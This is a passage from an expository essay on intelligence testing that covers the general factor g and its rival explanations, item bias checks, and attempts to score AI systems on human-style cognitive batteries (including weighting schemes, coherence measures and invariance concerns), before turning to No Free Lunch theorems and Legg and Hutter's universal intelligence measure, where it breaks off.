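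The follow-up, *Still just 1 g* (2008), used five batteries and a very different sample, 500 Dutch seamen of similar age. The batteries had many tests of perception and dexterity but few verbal ones. The correlations between their general factors were all at least 0.95, except those involving the Cattell Culture Fair Test, where the lowest was 0.77. That test has only four tasks, all similar kinds of reasoning with patterns, so, as with the ten verbal tests, its general factor probably includes whatever is peculiar to such tasks.

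The result also seems to hold for children. Floyd (2013), in *Are the General Factors From Different Child And Adolescent Intelligence Tests the Same?*, found strong correlations between general factors in five samples of 83 to 200 young people, each of whom took at least two of six tests. Floyd notes that developers can typically include no more than ten tasks in a battery.

But these batteries all come from one testing tradition. Their builders wanted to cover a wide range of mental abilities, and mostly used short tasks that one person could do alone in a test room. Johnson and colleagues excluded a test of aesthetic judgement because they didn't consider it directly relevant to cognitive ability. The Minnesota study had also left out tests of originality, drawing, hearing and social perception, to save time and avoid duplication. Its results therefore can't show whether a battery of those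 tests would produce the same g.

School tests come from a slightly different tradition, and they agree less closely with cognitive tests. Kaufman (2012) found that the general factor in school achievement tests overlaps a great deal with the one in cognitive tests but is not the same. The correlation between the two averaged 0.83, ranged from 0.77 to 0.94, and generally rose with age.

A correlation between general factors also doesn't mean that an individual will get the same IQ from any two tests. The factors are statistical estimates that exclude each test's peculiarities and measurement error, whereas an IQ score includes them. Grieder and colleagues compared longer and shorter IQ scores within each of three batteries, with over 1,600 people per battery. The scores agreed well for groups but often differed for individuals, especially those with very high or low IQs.

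A simple calculation shows how this can happen. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15. If two tests correlate at 0.9, the differences between people's two scores have a standard deviation of

15 × √(2 × (1 − 0.9)) ≈ 6.7 points

If the differences are normally distributed, about one person in seven would get two scores more than ten points apart. Such a gap might not matter to a researcher studying thousands of people, but it could matter a lot to a child whose school requires a minimum IQ for a special programme.

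### Why do the tests correlate?

The simplest explanation is that g is a real ability, or some property of the brain, that helps with every test. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) compare testing under this view to measuring temperature with a set of mediocre thermometers. The readings rise and fall together because they all respond to temperature, so it doesn't much matter which thermometers you use. If g is like temperature, a tester should favour the tests with the highest loadings on g, and leaving out an ability loses only some precision. The main weakness of this view is that psychologists still don't agree on what g is after a century of research.

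Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations between tests could arise without a single general ability. He supposed that the mind has many small components, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a random sample of them. Tests would then correlate because their samples overlap.

Suppose there are 1,000 bonds, and vocabulary uses 640 of them while arithmetic uses 490. By chance they will share about 0.64 × 0.49 × 1,000 ≈ 314. If the bonds are independent and equally important, the correlation is the number of shared bonds divided by the geometric mean of the two sample sizes:

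314 / √(640 × 490) ≈ 0.56

This matches the correlation in the table of four tests. If puzzles use 360 bonds and digit span uses 250, Thomson's model reproduces the rest of the table too. So a psychologist who has only the correlations can't tell whether they come from one ability or a thousand.

Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, argues in Spearman's defense that a bond that can help with any test is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson only divided g into pieces. This criticism is fair if the bonds are interchangeable, but weaker if the components have different functions. On Thomson's account, a battery is a sample of the mind, and too many similar tests would count the same components repeatedly.

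Van der Maas and his collaborators proposed another explanation, mutualism, in which abilities help one another grow. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more complicated explanations, and better reasoning helps the child work out what new words mean. In their model, ability i eventually settles at

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Here Kᵢ is the level ability i would reach by itself, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps it. If the model has only two abilities, their K values are uncorrelated and equally variable, and each ability helps the other with strength m, then the final abilities correlate at 2m / (1 + m²). With m = 0.2, the correlation is 0.38, even though nothing in the model affects both abilities from the start.

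Gilles Gignac objected that mutualism should make the correlations grow during childhood, whereas g seems stable from about age three. Van der Maas and colleagues responded that Gignac's main premise is wrong. They also think that common causes, overlapping processes and mutual help may all contribute.

*Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) offered a more specific version of the overlap idea, in which many different tests require executive processes, such as staying focused and ignoring distractions, along with verbal, spatial or other specific skills. A strength in one area can't make up for a failure in another. For example, if a person has a 50% chance of managing the executive part of a spatial puzzle and a 90% chance of managing the spatial part, their chance of solving it is 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%. Perfect spatial skill would raise that only to 50%.

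This bottleneck would explain why test scores correlate more strongly among people with lower ability, whose weak executive processes limit them on every test, and why repeating digits backwards has a higher g loading than repeating them forwards. But the theory is incomplete. Conway and colleagues admit that the original version treated the executive system as a black box. Deary, Cox and Ritchie, in *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook*, described the theory as one of a century-long series of attempts to get rid of g.

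In both mutualism and process overlap theory, g is an index, like socioeconomic status, which summarises a person's income and education rather than causing them. Kovacs and Conway (2019) still think IQ is useful, and they recommend a large, varied battery that reports strengths and weaknesses separately. Every explanation of g therefore supports using varied tests, but the explanations have different implications for omitting an ability. If g is a common cause, other tests can stand in for the missing one, whereas if g is an index, removing a component changes what it measures.

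They also recommend a test of fluid reasoning if there is time for only one test, because fluid ability, when measured by a group of tests, is statistically almost identical to g. But in the Minnesota data, Raven's Progressive Matrices, the best-known test of fluid reasoning, had a loading of only 0.67, compared with 0.81 or 0.82 for the three vocabulary tests. The researchers had modified the Raven test, though Sarraf and colleagues describe the same pattern in other batteries. They suggest that a single reasoning task captures only part of fluid ability, while a vocabulary test is a good guide to everything a person has managed to learn. A tester with time for two tests could combine one of each, as all three short IQ scores in the study by Grieder and colleagues did.

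### What do the batteries leave out?

People objected to the choice of tests almost as soon as mass testing began. In *The Reliability Of Intelligience Tests*, Lippmann (1922) imagined asking a committee of sports experts for a test of athletic ability that took no more than an hour and measured any man's capacity for his whole career. The committee could produce a test, but a sprinter and a golfer might reasonably disagree about whether it measured athletic ability.

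Boring called his statement that "Intelligence is what the tests test" a narrow definition, useful only as a starting point until further research could extend it, though out of context it might seem to define this objection away. He thought psychologists should have picked a more technical word than "intelligence". He also considered special abilities equally important, and mentioned competent army surgeons who had scored poorly on the tests.

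Louis Thurstone argued in 1938 that a single score leaves out too much, and proposed seven primary mental abilities, including verbal comprehension, number skill and memory. These abilities turned out to correlate, so psychologists could extract a general factor from them too. Thurstone later accepted correlated factors. CHC theory includes both broad abilities and g, so a tester who uses it doesn't have to choose between Thurstone and Spearman, but still has to decide which scores to report.

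In 1983, Howard Gardner proposed several separate intelligences, including musical, bodily and interpersonal ones. His objection is harder to settle with existing batteries because they don't measure these abilities. Robert Sternberg also argued that conventional tests measure analytical ability but neglect creative and practical ability. Psychometricians reply that standard batteries already include Gardner's linguistic, spatial and logical abilities, which correlate with one another, and that musical and athletic skills are better described as talents.

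The disagreement over talents is partly about words, but some of it can be tested. The batteries given to Dutch seamen included many dexterity tests and still produced nearly the same g, which is some evidence against treating every physical skill as a separate intelligence. The Minnesota study provides no such evidence about originality and social perception, because it left out the tests of those abilities. A low correlation with g would show that g doesn't summarise an ability, but the ability could still be important.

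In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), Stephen Jay Gould made a different objection, that psychologists had mistaken a mathematical summary for a thing in the head. He argued partly that the same correlations allow more than one set of factors. For example, the table below shows two equally accurate descriptions of a battery of verbal and spatial tests.

| | General factor | Verbal-versus-spatial factor | Verbal factor | Spatial factor |
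|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each verbal test | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Each spatial test | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.14 | 0.71 |

We calculate the correlation between two tests by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the results. With the general and contrast factors, two verbal tests correlate at 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and a verbal test correlates with a spatial one at 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.20. The verbal and spatial factors give the same correlations without a general factor, so we can't determine mathematically which description is true.

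Psychometricians can reply that verbal and spatial tests still correlate at 0.20. The second description accounts for this by giving every test a small loading on the factor it isn't meant to measure. If each test instead loads only on its own factor, the two factors must correlate at 0.20 / 0.52, or about 0.38, and a general factor can summarise that correlation. Gould was right that extracting g doesn't prove it is a single cause. But people's scores on these tests do correlate positively, and whatever the cause, an index based on those correlations can help predict school and job performance.

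### Choosing the individual questions

After choosing the subtests, test builders choose the questions, or items. They usually write more than they need and try them on a sample of people. They drop items that nearly everyone gets right or wrong, and items that high scorers are no more likely to solve than low scorers. This makes the total score more reliable, but it also removes anything unrelated to the rest of the test. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, the tester similarly dropped reaction time because it didn't correlate with vocabulary. Some of the agreement within a test therefore comes from how its builders selected the items.

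Builders also check whether items are unfair to particular groups. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of getting it right:

P(correct | ability, group A) ≠ P(correct | ability, group B)

A common check is to compare people with similar total scores. In an invented example, 400 people from each of two groups take a test. Group A has 100 low scorers and 300 high scorers, while group B has 300 low scorers and 100 high scorers.

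| Share answering correctly | Item 1, group A | Item 1, group B | Item 2, group A | Item 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers | 40% | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| High scorers | 80% | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Everyone | 70% | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Item 1 shows no DIF, because people with similar total scores do equally well on it in both groups, even though group B does 20 percentage points worse overall. Item 2 does show DIF. Group A does 20 percentage points worse than group B at each score level, although both groups get 60% overall. The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the levels into a single odds ratio, which is about 0.35 for item 2. This means group A's odds of answering correctly are roughly a third of those for people in group B with similar scores.

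An item with DIF can be a good one. A question about cricket may be unfair in a reasoning test but fair in a test of sports knowledge, so test builders still have to decide what the item is meant to measure.

The check can also miss bias that affects the whole test, because it matches people by their total score on that same test. If every item were harder for group A by about the same amount, people with equal totals would not have equal ability, and no single item would stand out. To detect this, testers need evidence from outside the test, such as whether people from both groups with the same score do equally well at school. That evidence can be misleading too if the schools treat the groups differently.

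## Can a human cognitive battery measure a machine?

Psychologists designed cognitive batteries for people, and AI researchers have begun giving versions of them to machines. The most detailed attempt is *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025 with 32 co-authors, including Kevin McGrew, who helped develop CHC theory. It compares machines with a well-educated adult in ten domains adapted from that theory, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 57%.

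The table shows each model's score as a percentage of the points available in each domain. The last column lists office weights, an invented alternative to the equal ones.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Office weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 80 | 90 | 20% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 60 | 100 | 25% |
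| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 40 | 100 | 15% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 70 | 20% |
| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 20 | 40 | 5% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user mentioned earlier that day | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil | 40 | 40 | 5% |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 40 | 3% |
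| Auditory processing | Tell whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 60 | 1% |
| Speed | Quickly choose the larger of two numbers | 30 | 30 | 1% |
| Total with equal weights | | 27 | 57 | |
| Total with office weights | | 40 | 78 | |

Within a domain, some abilities are worth more points than others. Induction, or working out a rule from examples, is worth four of the ten points for reasoning, while planning is worth one. GPT-5 lost two points on induction and one on adaptation, which requires inferring an unstated sorting rule from feedback on guesses.

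Hendrycks and colleagues specify kinds of tasks instead of a fixed set of questions. Testers can judge a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time, so developers can't simply train on the answers. But two careful testers may give the same system different scores.

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, explain that developers freeze a model after training, so it can't keep learning from its users. They thought closing this gap would take a breakthrough, while ordinary engineering could close the others. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that some public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note, Khoja was more confident in this forecast because of newer models.

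Scores for those newer models are hard to find. In August 2026 the official website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used the scores in the original paper. The 57% is therefore the score of a model more than a year old, and it is little evidence about GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

### How much do the weights matter?

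Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to emphasise breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. The office weights suit someone whose job is mostly reading, writing and analysing documents. They give GPT-5

0.20 × 90 + 0.25 × 100 + 0.15 × 100 + 0.20 × 70 + 0.05 × (40 + 0 + 40) + 0.03 × 40 + 0.01 × (60 + 30) ≈ 78

The score rises by 21 points because GPT-5's four best domains now have 80% of the weight instead of 40%. Someone who wanted an assistant to learn a family's habits over several years would give more weight to storage. If storage had 30% of the weight and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%.

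A tester can get a similar effect by leaving domains out. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also uses CHC theory to measure generality, but keeps only five domains and measures memory and speed separately. Removing speed and the three memory domains from GPT-5's profile would raise its plain average from 57% to 77%.

No choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead, however, because GPT-5 did at least as well in all ten domains. A perfect score also requires full marks in every domain whatever the weights are, as long as every domain has some weight. But the weights affect how close a system seems to a perfect score, so they matter for a threshold such as Khoja's 95%. With equal weights, a system could reach 95% with half marks for storage and full marks for everything else.

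The 78% also isn't an estimate of how much office work GPT-5 could do. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't directly predict automation, and choosing weights with an office in mind doesn't change that. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains why such predictions need more evidence. One study might show that a model answers legal questions well, and another that lawyers catch most of the errors in an AI system's drafts. Together they wouldn't show that a law firm could rely on the model unless they concerned the same system and the same kind of work. Companies advertised some legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented information) because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

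### Can a strength make up for a weakness?

An average lets a system make up for a complete failure in one domain by doing well in others. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% while having a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile with the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing the total instead, using the generalised mean:

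AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here sᵢ is the score in domain i, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which for ten domains is the tenth root of the product of the scores. With p = −1, it is the harmonic mean. If there were only two domains, a system that scored 90 in one and 10 in the other would have means of 50, 30 and 18, respectively.

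Fourati then averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1:

AGI_AUC = ½ ∫₋₁¹ AGIₚ dp

| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −1 | AGI_AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

Fourati starts from a total of 58 for GPT-5 instead of 57, which makes little difference. The 16 in the table is more misleading. GPT-5's true geometric mean is 0, because one of the ten scores is 0, which makes their product 0. Fourati gets 16 by replacing the zero with a millionth of full marks so that the calculation doesn't fail. Using 1% instead would have given about 39, and using a trillionth about 4.

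The final score depends less on this choice, since GPT-5 would still get about 22 with a true zero. But the measure is so severe that a system with full marks in nine domains and none in the tenth would score less than 40. That may be reasonable if the system can't reason, but it seems wrong if the system can't hear, because a deaf person can be highly intelligent.

Fourati argues that 24 is more realistic than 58 because it is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence because a percentage of puzzles solved isn't on the same scale as a percentage of an educated adult's abilities. The match also depends on which test is chosen. On MindCube, a test of spatial memory, GPT-5 scored 59.7%, which is close to the ordinary average of 58.

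How a tester groups tasks can matter even more than the formula. CHC theorists have often treated long-term storage and retrieval as one broad ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same, GPT-5 would have scored 20 in the combined domain, and its geometric mean over the resulting nine domains would have been 54 instead of 0. Fourati calculates that applying the geometric mean within domains, by contrast, would lower GPT-5's reasoning score from 70 to 19, or to 5 if all five reasoning abilities had equal weight.

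### Weighting by importance and stability

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to equal weights for a different reason. A slow system can still learn and reason over time, but one that retains nothing can't build on its experience, so storage shouldn't count the same as speed. Reynolds proposes weighting each domain by its centrality, or how important it is to the other abilities:

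wᵢ = λgᵢ + (1 − λ)sᵢ

In this formula, gᵢ reflects how strongly the domain loads on the g factor in people, and sᵢ is a judgement of how much other abilities depend on that domain. Each set of weights sums to 1. Reynolds would vary λ from 0.6 to 0.9 and report the resulting range of scores.

The example weights don't fit the argument very well. Reasoning counts for 14%, knowledge and mathematics 13% each, working memory 12%, reading and writing together 12%, vision and hearing 8% each, storage and retrieval 7% each, and speed 6%. Storage counts for slightly more than speed but less than under equal weights. GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to about 64%, even though its worst failure is the one Reynolds complains about.

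Relying on human loadings makes this kind of result likely. A loading shows how well a test predicts differences between people, not how much a mind needs the ability being tested. Yudkowsky's objection to wage data applies here too. An ability that nearly everyone has, such as remembering yesterday, explains little of the difference between healthy adults.

Reynolds also wants to know whether abilities last, and proposes three measures of stability, each from 0 to 1:

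- Profile stability (pCSI) is (1 + r) / 2, where r is the average correlation between a system's original domain scores and its scores under changed conditions, such as different wording or a shorter context window (the amount of text a model can use at once).
- Durable learning (dCSI) is the share of newly taught material that the system still knows after one, three and seven days. Each retest takes place in a fresh session without notes.
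- Error decay (eCSI) is I × (1 − B), where I is the proportional fall in errors over several attempts and B is the share of all changes in the error rate that were for the worse.

For example, if a system's error rate goes from 80% to 40%, then back up to 60% and finally down to 20%, it has removed three-quarters of its errors, so I = 0.75. The error rate moved by 100 points in all, 20 of them upwards, so B = 0.2 and eCSI is 0.6. The overall stability score is the geometric mean of the three measures:

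CSI = (pCSI × dCSI × eCSI)^(1/3)

A system that scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 gets about 0.55, compared with an ordinary average of 0.67. Reynolds gives only made-up results, so nobody yet knows how real systems would do. Durable learning looks the most useful of the three because it directly tests the ability on which GPT-5 scored zero. Profile stability needs more care because the correlation would still be perfect if every score fell by half, so Reynolds would report the fall in the average separately.

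### Google DeepMind's framework

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind in March 2026, proposed another set of ten abilities. It drew on brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of thinking as well as psychological tests. Eight of the abilities are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

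Attention and metacognition have their own domains, but mathematics and reading no longer do. Burnell and colleagues don't count speed as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they would still measure it across all the tasks.

They also set out rules for choosing tests. Each task should target one specific ability, and testers should keep the questions private so that developers can't train on them. An independent party should check the tasks and the results. Each faculty should be tested in several formats, in case a system is unusually good or bad at one of them, such as multiple choice. The tasks should range from easy for people to the limits of human ability, because a battery of only hard problems would miss easy tasks that machines fail. By these standards, existing benchmarks have large gaps, especially in learning, attention, metacognition and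 social cognition.

Burnell and colleagues make the human comparison more explicit than it is in *A Definition of AGI*, where a tester has to judge what a well-educated adult could do. They would give people and machines the same tasks, instructions and tools. The people would be a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. For each faculty, the tester would report the percentage of people that the system outperforms, along with the uncertainty. So far the published profiles are all of hypothetical systems.

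Percentile profiles are easy to understand but can mislead. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that beats the human median on all ten faculties as matching the abilities of at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but "human level" is a much higher standard when it applies to every faculty at once, because a typical person is above the median on some and below it on others. If human scores followed a normal distribution and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, only one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. Under the same assumptions, a system exactly at the median on every faculty would match or beat only one person in eleven on all of them.

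Another difficulty is that a system can make up for an ability it lacks. It may use a long context window in place of lasting memory, or search a database because it can't reliably recall facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion". Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use, but they admit that a history quiz doesn't measure memory if the system can look up the answers.

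Reynolds suggests taking the tools away gradually. In an invented example, two systems each score 80% on retrieval with all their tools. One falls to 45% when the tools work badly and to 20% without them, while the other falls only to 70% and then 65%. The second system can retrieve well on its own, and its tools improve that ability, much as a person with a good memory may still keep a diary. Removing tools gradually seems a sensible way to find out what the model itself can do, but a customer who will always have the tools may care only about the score with them.

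### Does a test measure the same thing in a machine?

The most serious objection, however the scores are combined, is that a human intelligence test might measure one thing in people and another in machines, in the same way that Yudkowsky's imaginary "Fly-Q" test worked for pigeons but not for aeroplanes. A test without this problem has measurement invariance, meaning here that it shows no differential item functioning between people and machines. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that without evidence of invariance, nobody should treat a machine's score on a human test as a measure of the human trait. They compare doing so to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot was dead.

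In a backward digit span test, a person hears a list of digits and has to hold them in mind to repeat them in reverse. A language model that receives the digits as text can still refer to them while it answers, so the test may show only that it can copy and reorder text. GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text but none for reasoning, which would be very strange in a person.

A person's reaction time depends on their nervous system, but an AI system's response time also depends on its chips and network connection. A company could raise a model's speed score by buying faster hardware, without changing the model.

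Raven's Progressive Matrices provide direct evidence of a similar problem. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given descriptions of the puzzles than when given the pictures. A person with good eyesight who answers wrongly has usually failed to find the pattern, but these models may have failed to see the picture properly. A tester who counts the picture puzzles as a reasoning test and also has a separate vision domain may therefore penalise the same weakness twice.

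Invariance can fail even when machines and people get similar scores. Sühr and colleagues use personality tests as their main example. Suppose a questionnaire includes the statements "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", each rated from 1 to 5, with the second rating reversed so that a higher score always means more extraversion. A model that answers 4 to everything scores 4 and 2, for an average of 3. Human averages are often close to the middle of the scale, so the model appears to have an ordinary human personality even though it gave the same answer to two opposite statements.

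To check for this, psychometricians compare how each item relates to the trait. A common model is

xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where xᵢ is the score on item i, ξ is the trait, λᵢ is the item's loading, αᵢ is the score expected when the trait is at zero, and εᵢ is random error. If λᵢ or αᵢ differs between people and machines, the same score can mean different things. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) describes earlier findings that when language models take human questionnaires, the usual traits often break up into factors that mostly reflect which items have reversed scoring. This could mean that the models lack the traits, or only that the questionnaires don't suit them.

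The same check is harder for a battery like the one in *A Definition of AGI*, because the check needs scores from many AI models. These models aren't a natural population like adults in one country. Many are versions of one another, and the loadings would depend on which ones the tester included. Even if the tester found a general factor among these models, it might not be the same factor as in people.

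The long record of research on CHC theory doesn't show that tests based on it are valid for AI systems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that standard procedures make a human test repeatable, but don't show that it measures the same thing in an AI system. The theory does have the advantage that psychologists developed it before anyone needed it to judge AI. But Hendrycks and colleagues had AI in mind when they chose how to adapt the tests and weight the domains, so those choices lack that independence.

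How much the objection matters depends on what the tester claims. "GPT-5 can't recall what a user said yesterday" is a statement about a task and doesn't depend on a theory of human memory. A score that adds up many such statements can still be a useful checklist of what an educated adult can do and a machine can't. Olawale Salaudeen co-wrote both *A Definition of AGI* and the paper by Sühr and colleagues, and the two papers' positions are consistent if the score is only a checklist.

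The objection matters much more when someone uses the score to predict performance on other tasks. A psychologist can use a few short tests to predict how well a person will do at school because people's abilities correlate in a known way. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long projects, but they accept that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to real work. Until that is shown, a score of 40% for working memory can't support the same predictions about a machine as a low score would about a person.

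### Is human intelligence general?

Even if the tests worked perfectly, a human battery might be the wrong standard. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun (2026), argue that human intelligence isn't general. They say that evolution made people good at tasks that mattered for survival, and that people think their intelligence is general because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he plays poorly compared with a computer. Bats can navigate by echolocation, which people can't do well.

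They therefore think it is inconsistent to define *general* intelligence as matching a well-educated adult. The psychologist Alison Gopnik also told Scientific American that general intelligence doesn't exist, in people or machines, because different abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are bad at long-term planning.

Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already replied to the argument on X in December 2025. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, they said it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every possible environment. In their view, a human brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people's time and memory are always limited, and that within realistic limits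 they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Both sides have a point, as a simple example shows. Suppose a rule determines which settings of ten switches turn on a lamp. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits. A person could still follow any of them by writing out a table with 1,024 lines, which supports Hassabis. But with a hundred switches the table would need more than a million trillion trillion lines, so people could follow only rules with some pattern they could use, which supports Goldfeder and colleagues.

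But the same limit applies to every physical machine. If "general" means able to solve every possible problem, nothing is general and the word is useless. In ordinary use, generality is a matter of degree, and a person is more general than a chess program that always wins. This weaker meaning is enough for *A Definition of AGI*. Still, Goldfeder and colleagues are right that a human standard doesn't count useful abilities that people lack. A system with full marks in all ten domains would score 100% whether or not it could also predict protein shapes.

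Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to outperform people at any human task and can also learn useful tasks beyond human ability. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. This addresses a weakness of the ten-domain battery, which tests little learning outside the storage domain. But nobody can time a system on every skill, so a tester would still have to choose which to include. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the choice to tasks with "utility" but leave open whether that means economic value, agreement within society or something else.

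## Is there a neutral weighting over all possible tasks?

A test that includes every possible task and counts them all equally can give every system the same score. This is a problem for testers who want to include every task so that nobody can help a system by leaving out the ones it fails.

### Why equal weights produce a tie

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved this for search problems, in which a method tries options one after another to find good results. Suppose three boxes are in a row, and each is empty or holds a coin. There are 2³ = 8 ways to fill the boxes, and each is a separate problem. A method can open two boxes, and its score is the number of coins it finds.

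Two methods start with the left box. The "neighbour" method opens the middle box next if the left box held a coin, and the right box if it didn't. This is sensible if coins tend to lie next to each other. The "contrary" method does the opposite.

| Left, middle, right | Neighbour | Contrary |
|---|---|---|
| empty, empty, empty | 0 | 0 |
| empty, empty, coin | 1 | 0 |
| empty, coin, coin | 1 | 1 |
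| coin, empty, empty | 1 | 1 |
| coin, coin, empty | 2 | 1 |
| coin, coin, coin | 2 | 2 |
| empty, coin, empty | 0 | 1 |
| coin, empty, coin | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

In the first six problems, where coins and empty boxes sit in blocks, the neighbour method wins 7 coins to 5. In the last two, where they alternate, it loses 3 to 1. The totals, 8 coins each, must be equal because the first box gives no information about the others. Whatever it contains, four problems remain possible, and each unopened box holds a coin in two of them.

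The theorem covers any finite number of options and results, any score that depends only on the results a method has found, and methods that choose at random. It assumes that a method never gets credit for trying the same option twice. The conclusion can sound absurd. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that if the goal is to find the lowest point of a landscape, a method that always walks uphill does as well on average as one that walks downhill.

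Some methods may still be better than others in practice. Wolpert treats the equal weights as a mathematical tool and doesn't recommend them as a description of the world. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition for a tie. Every problem in the set must be equally likely, and shuffling the results of any problem among its options must produce another problem in the set. The six problems with blocks fail this condition, because shuffling "coin, coin, empty" can give "coin, empty, coin". Igel and Toussaint think the kinds of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy it either. But Wolpert adds that to choose a method, you need to know how the real world differs from uniform, not just that it does. In the coin example, you would need to know that coins come in blocks.

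*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) applies the result to tests of intelligence. The test consists of every environment that has a given number of states and never returns to an earlier state. If all of these environments have equal weight, every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. Learning is useless because past events in such a collection of environments are no guide to future ones. A measure that ranks agents therefore has to give some environments more weight than others.

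### Weighting environments by simplicity

The best-known proposal favours simple environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

It has the same form as a task battery's weighted total, with environments in place of tasks:

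- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after the agent's actions.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
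- Υ(π), the capital Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's overall score.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment with a complexity of 2 bits has a weight of a quarter, and one with 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. The weights cannot all be equal, because the set of environments E is infinite and the weights have to add up to a finite total.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights with Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. When an intelligence test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 as its first four terms, and its fifth is 58. People who answer 10 are assuming that simple rules are more likely, and agents that make the same assumption score higher under these weights. Yudkowsky's suggestion to treat simple goals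 as more probable relies on much the same idea.

The formula ranks some easy cases sensibly. Deep Blue scores very low because it fails at many games much simpler than chess, and chess is only one environment, which takes a fairly long program to describe. An agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, because using such a table helps a little in almost every environment.

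Hibbard objects that Occam's razor is about answers, whereas the programs in this formula are questions. Longer programs are harder questions, so there is a case for giving them more weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) similarly objects that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or fewer determine almost the whole score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Hibbard accepts that some bias towards simpler environments is unavoidable, because infinitely many weights can have a finite total only if they eventually shrink towards zero.

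### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter's formula assumes a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. There are infinitely many such machines, and a task that needs a long program on one may need only a short program on another.

Suppose two machines assign these complexities to environments A and B.

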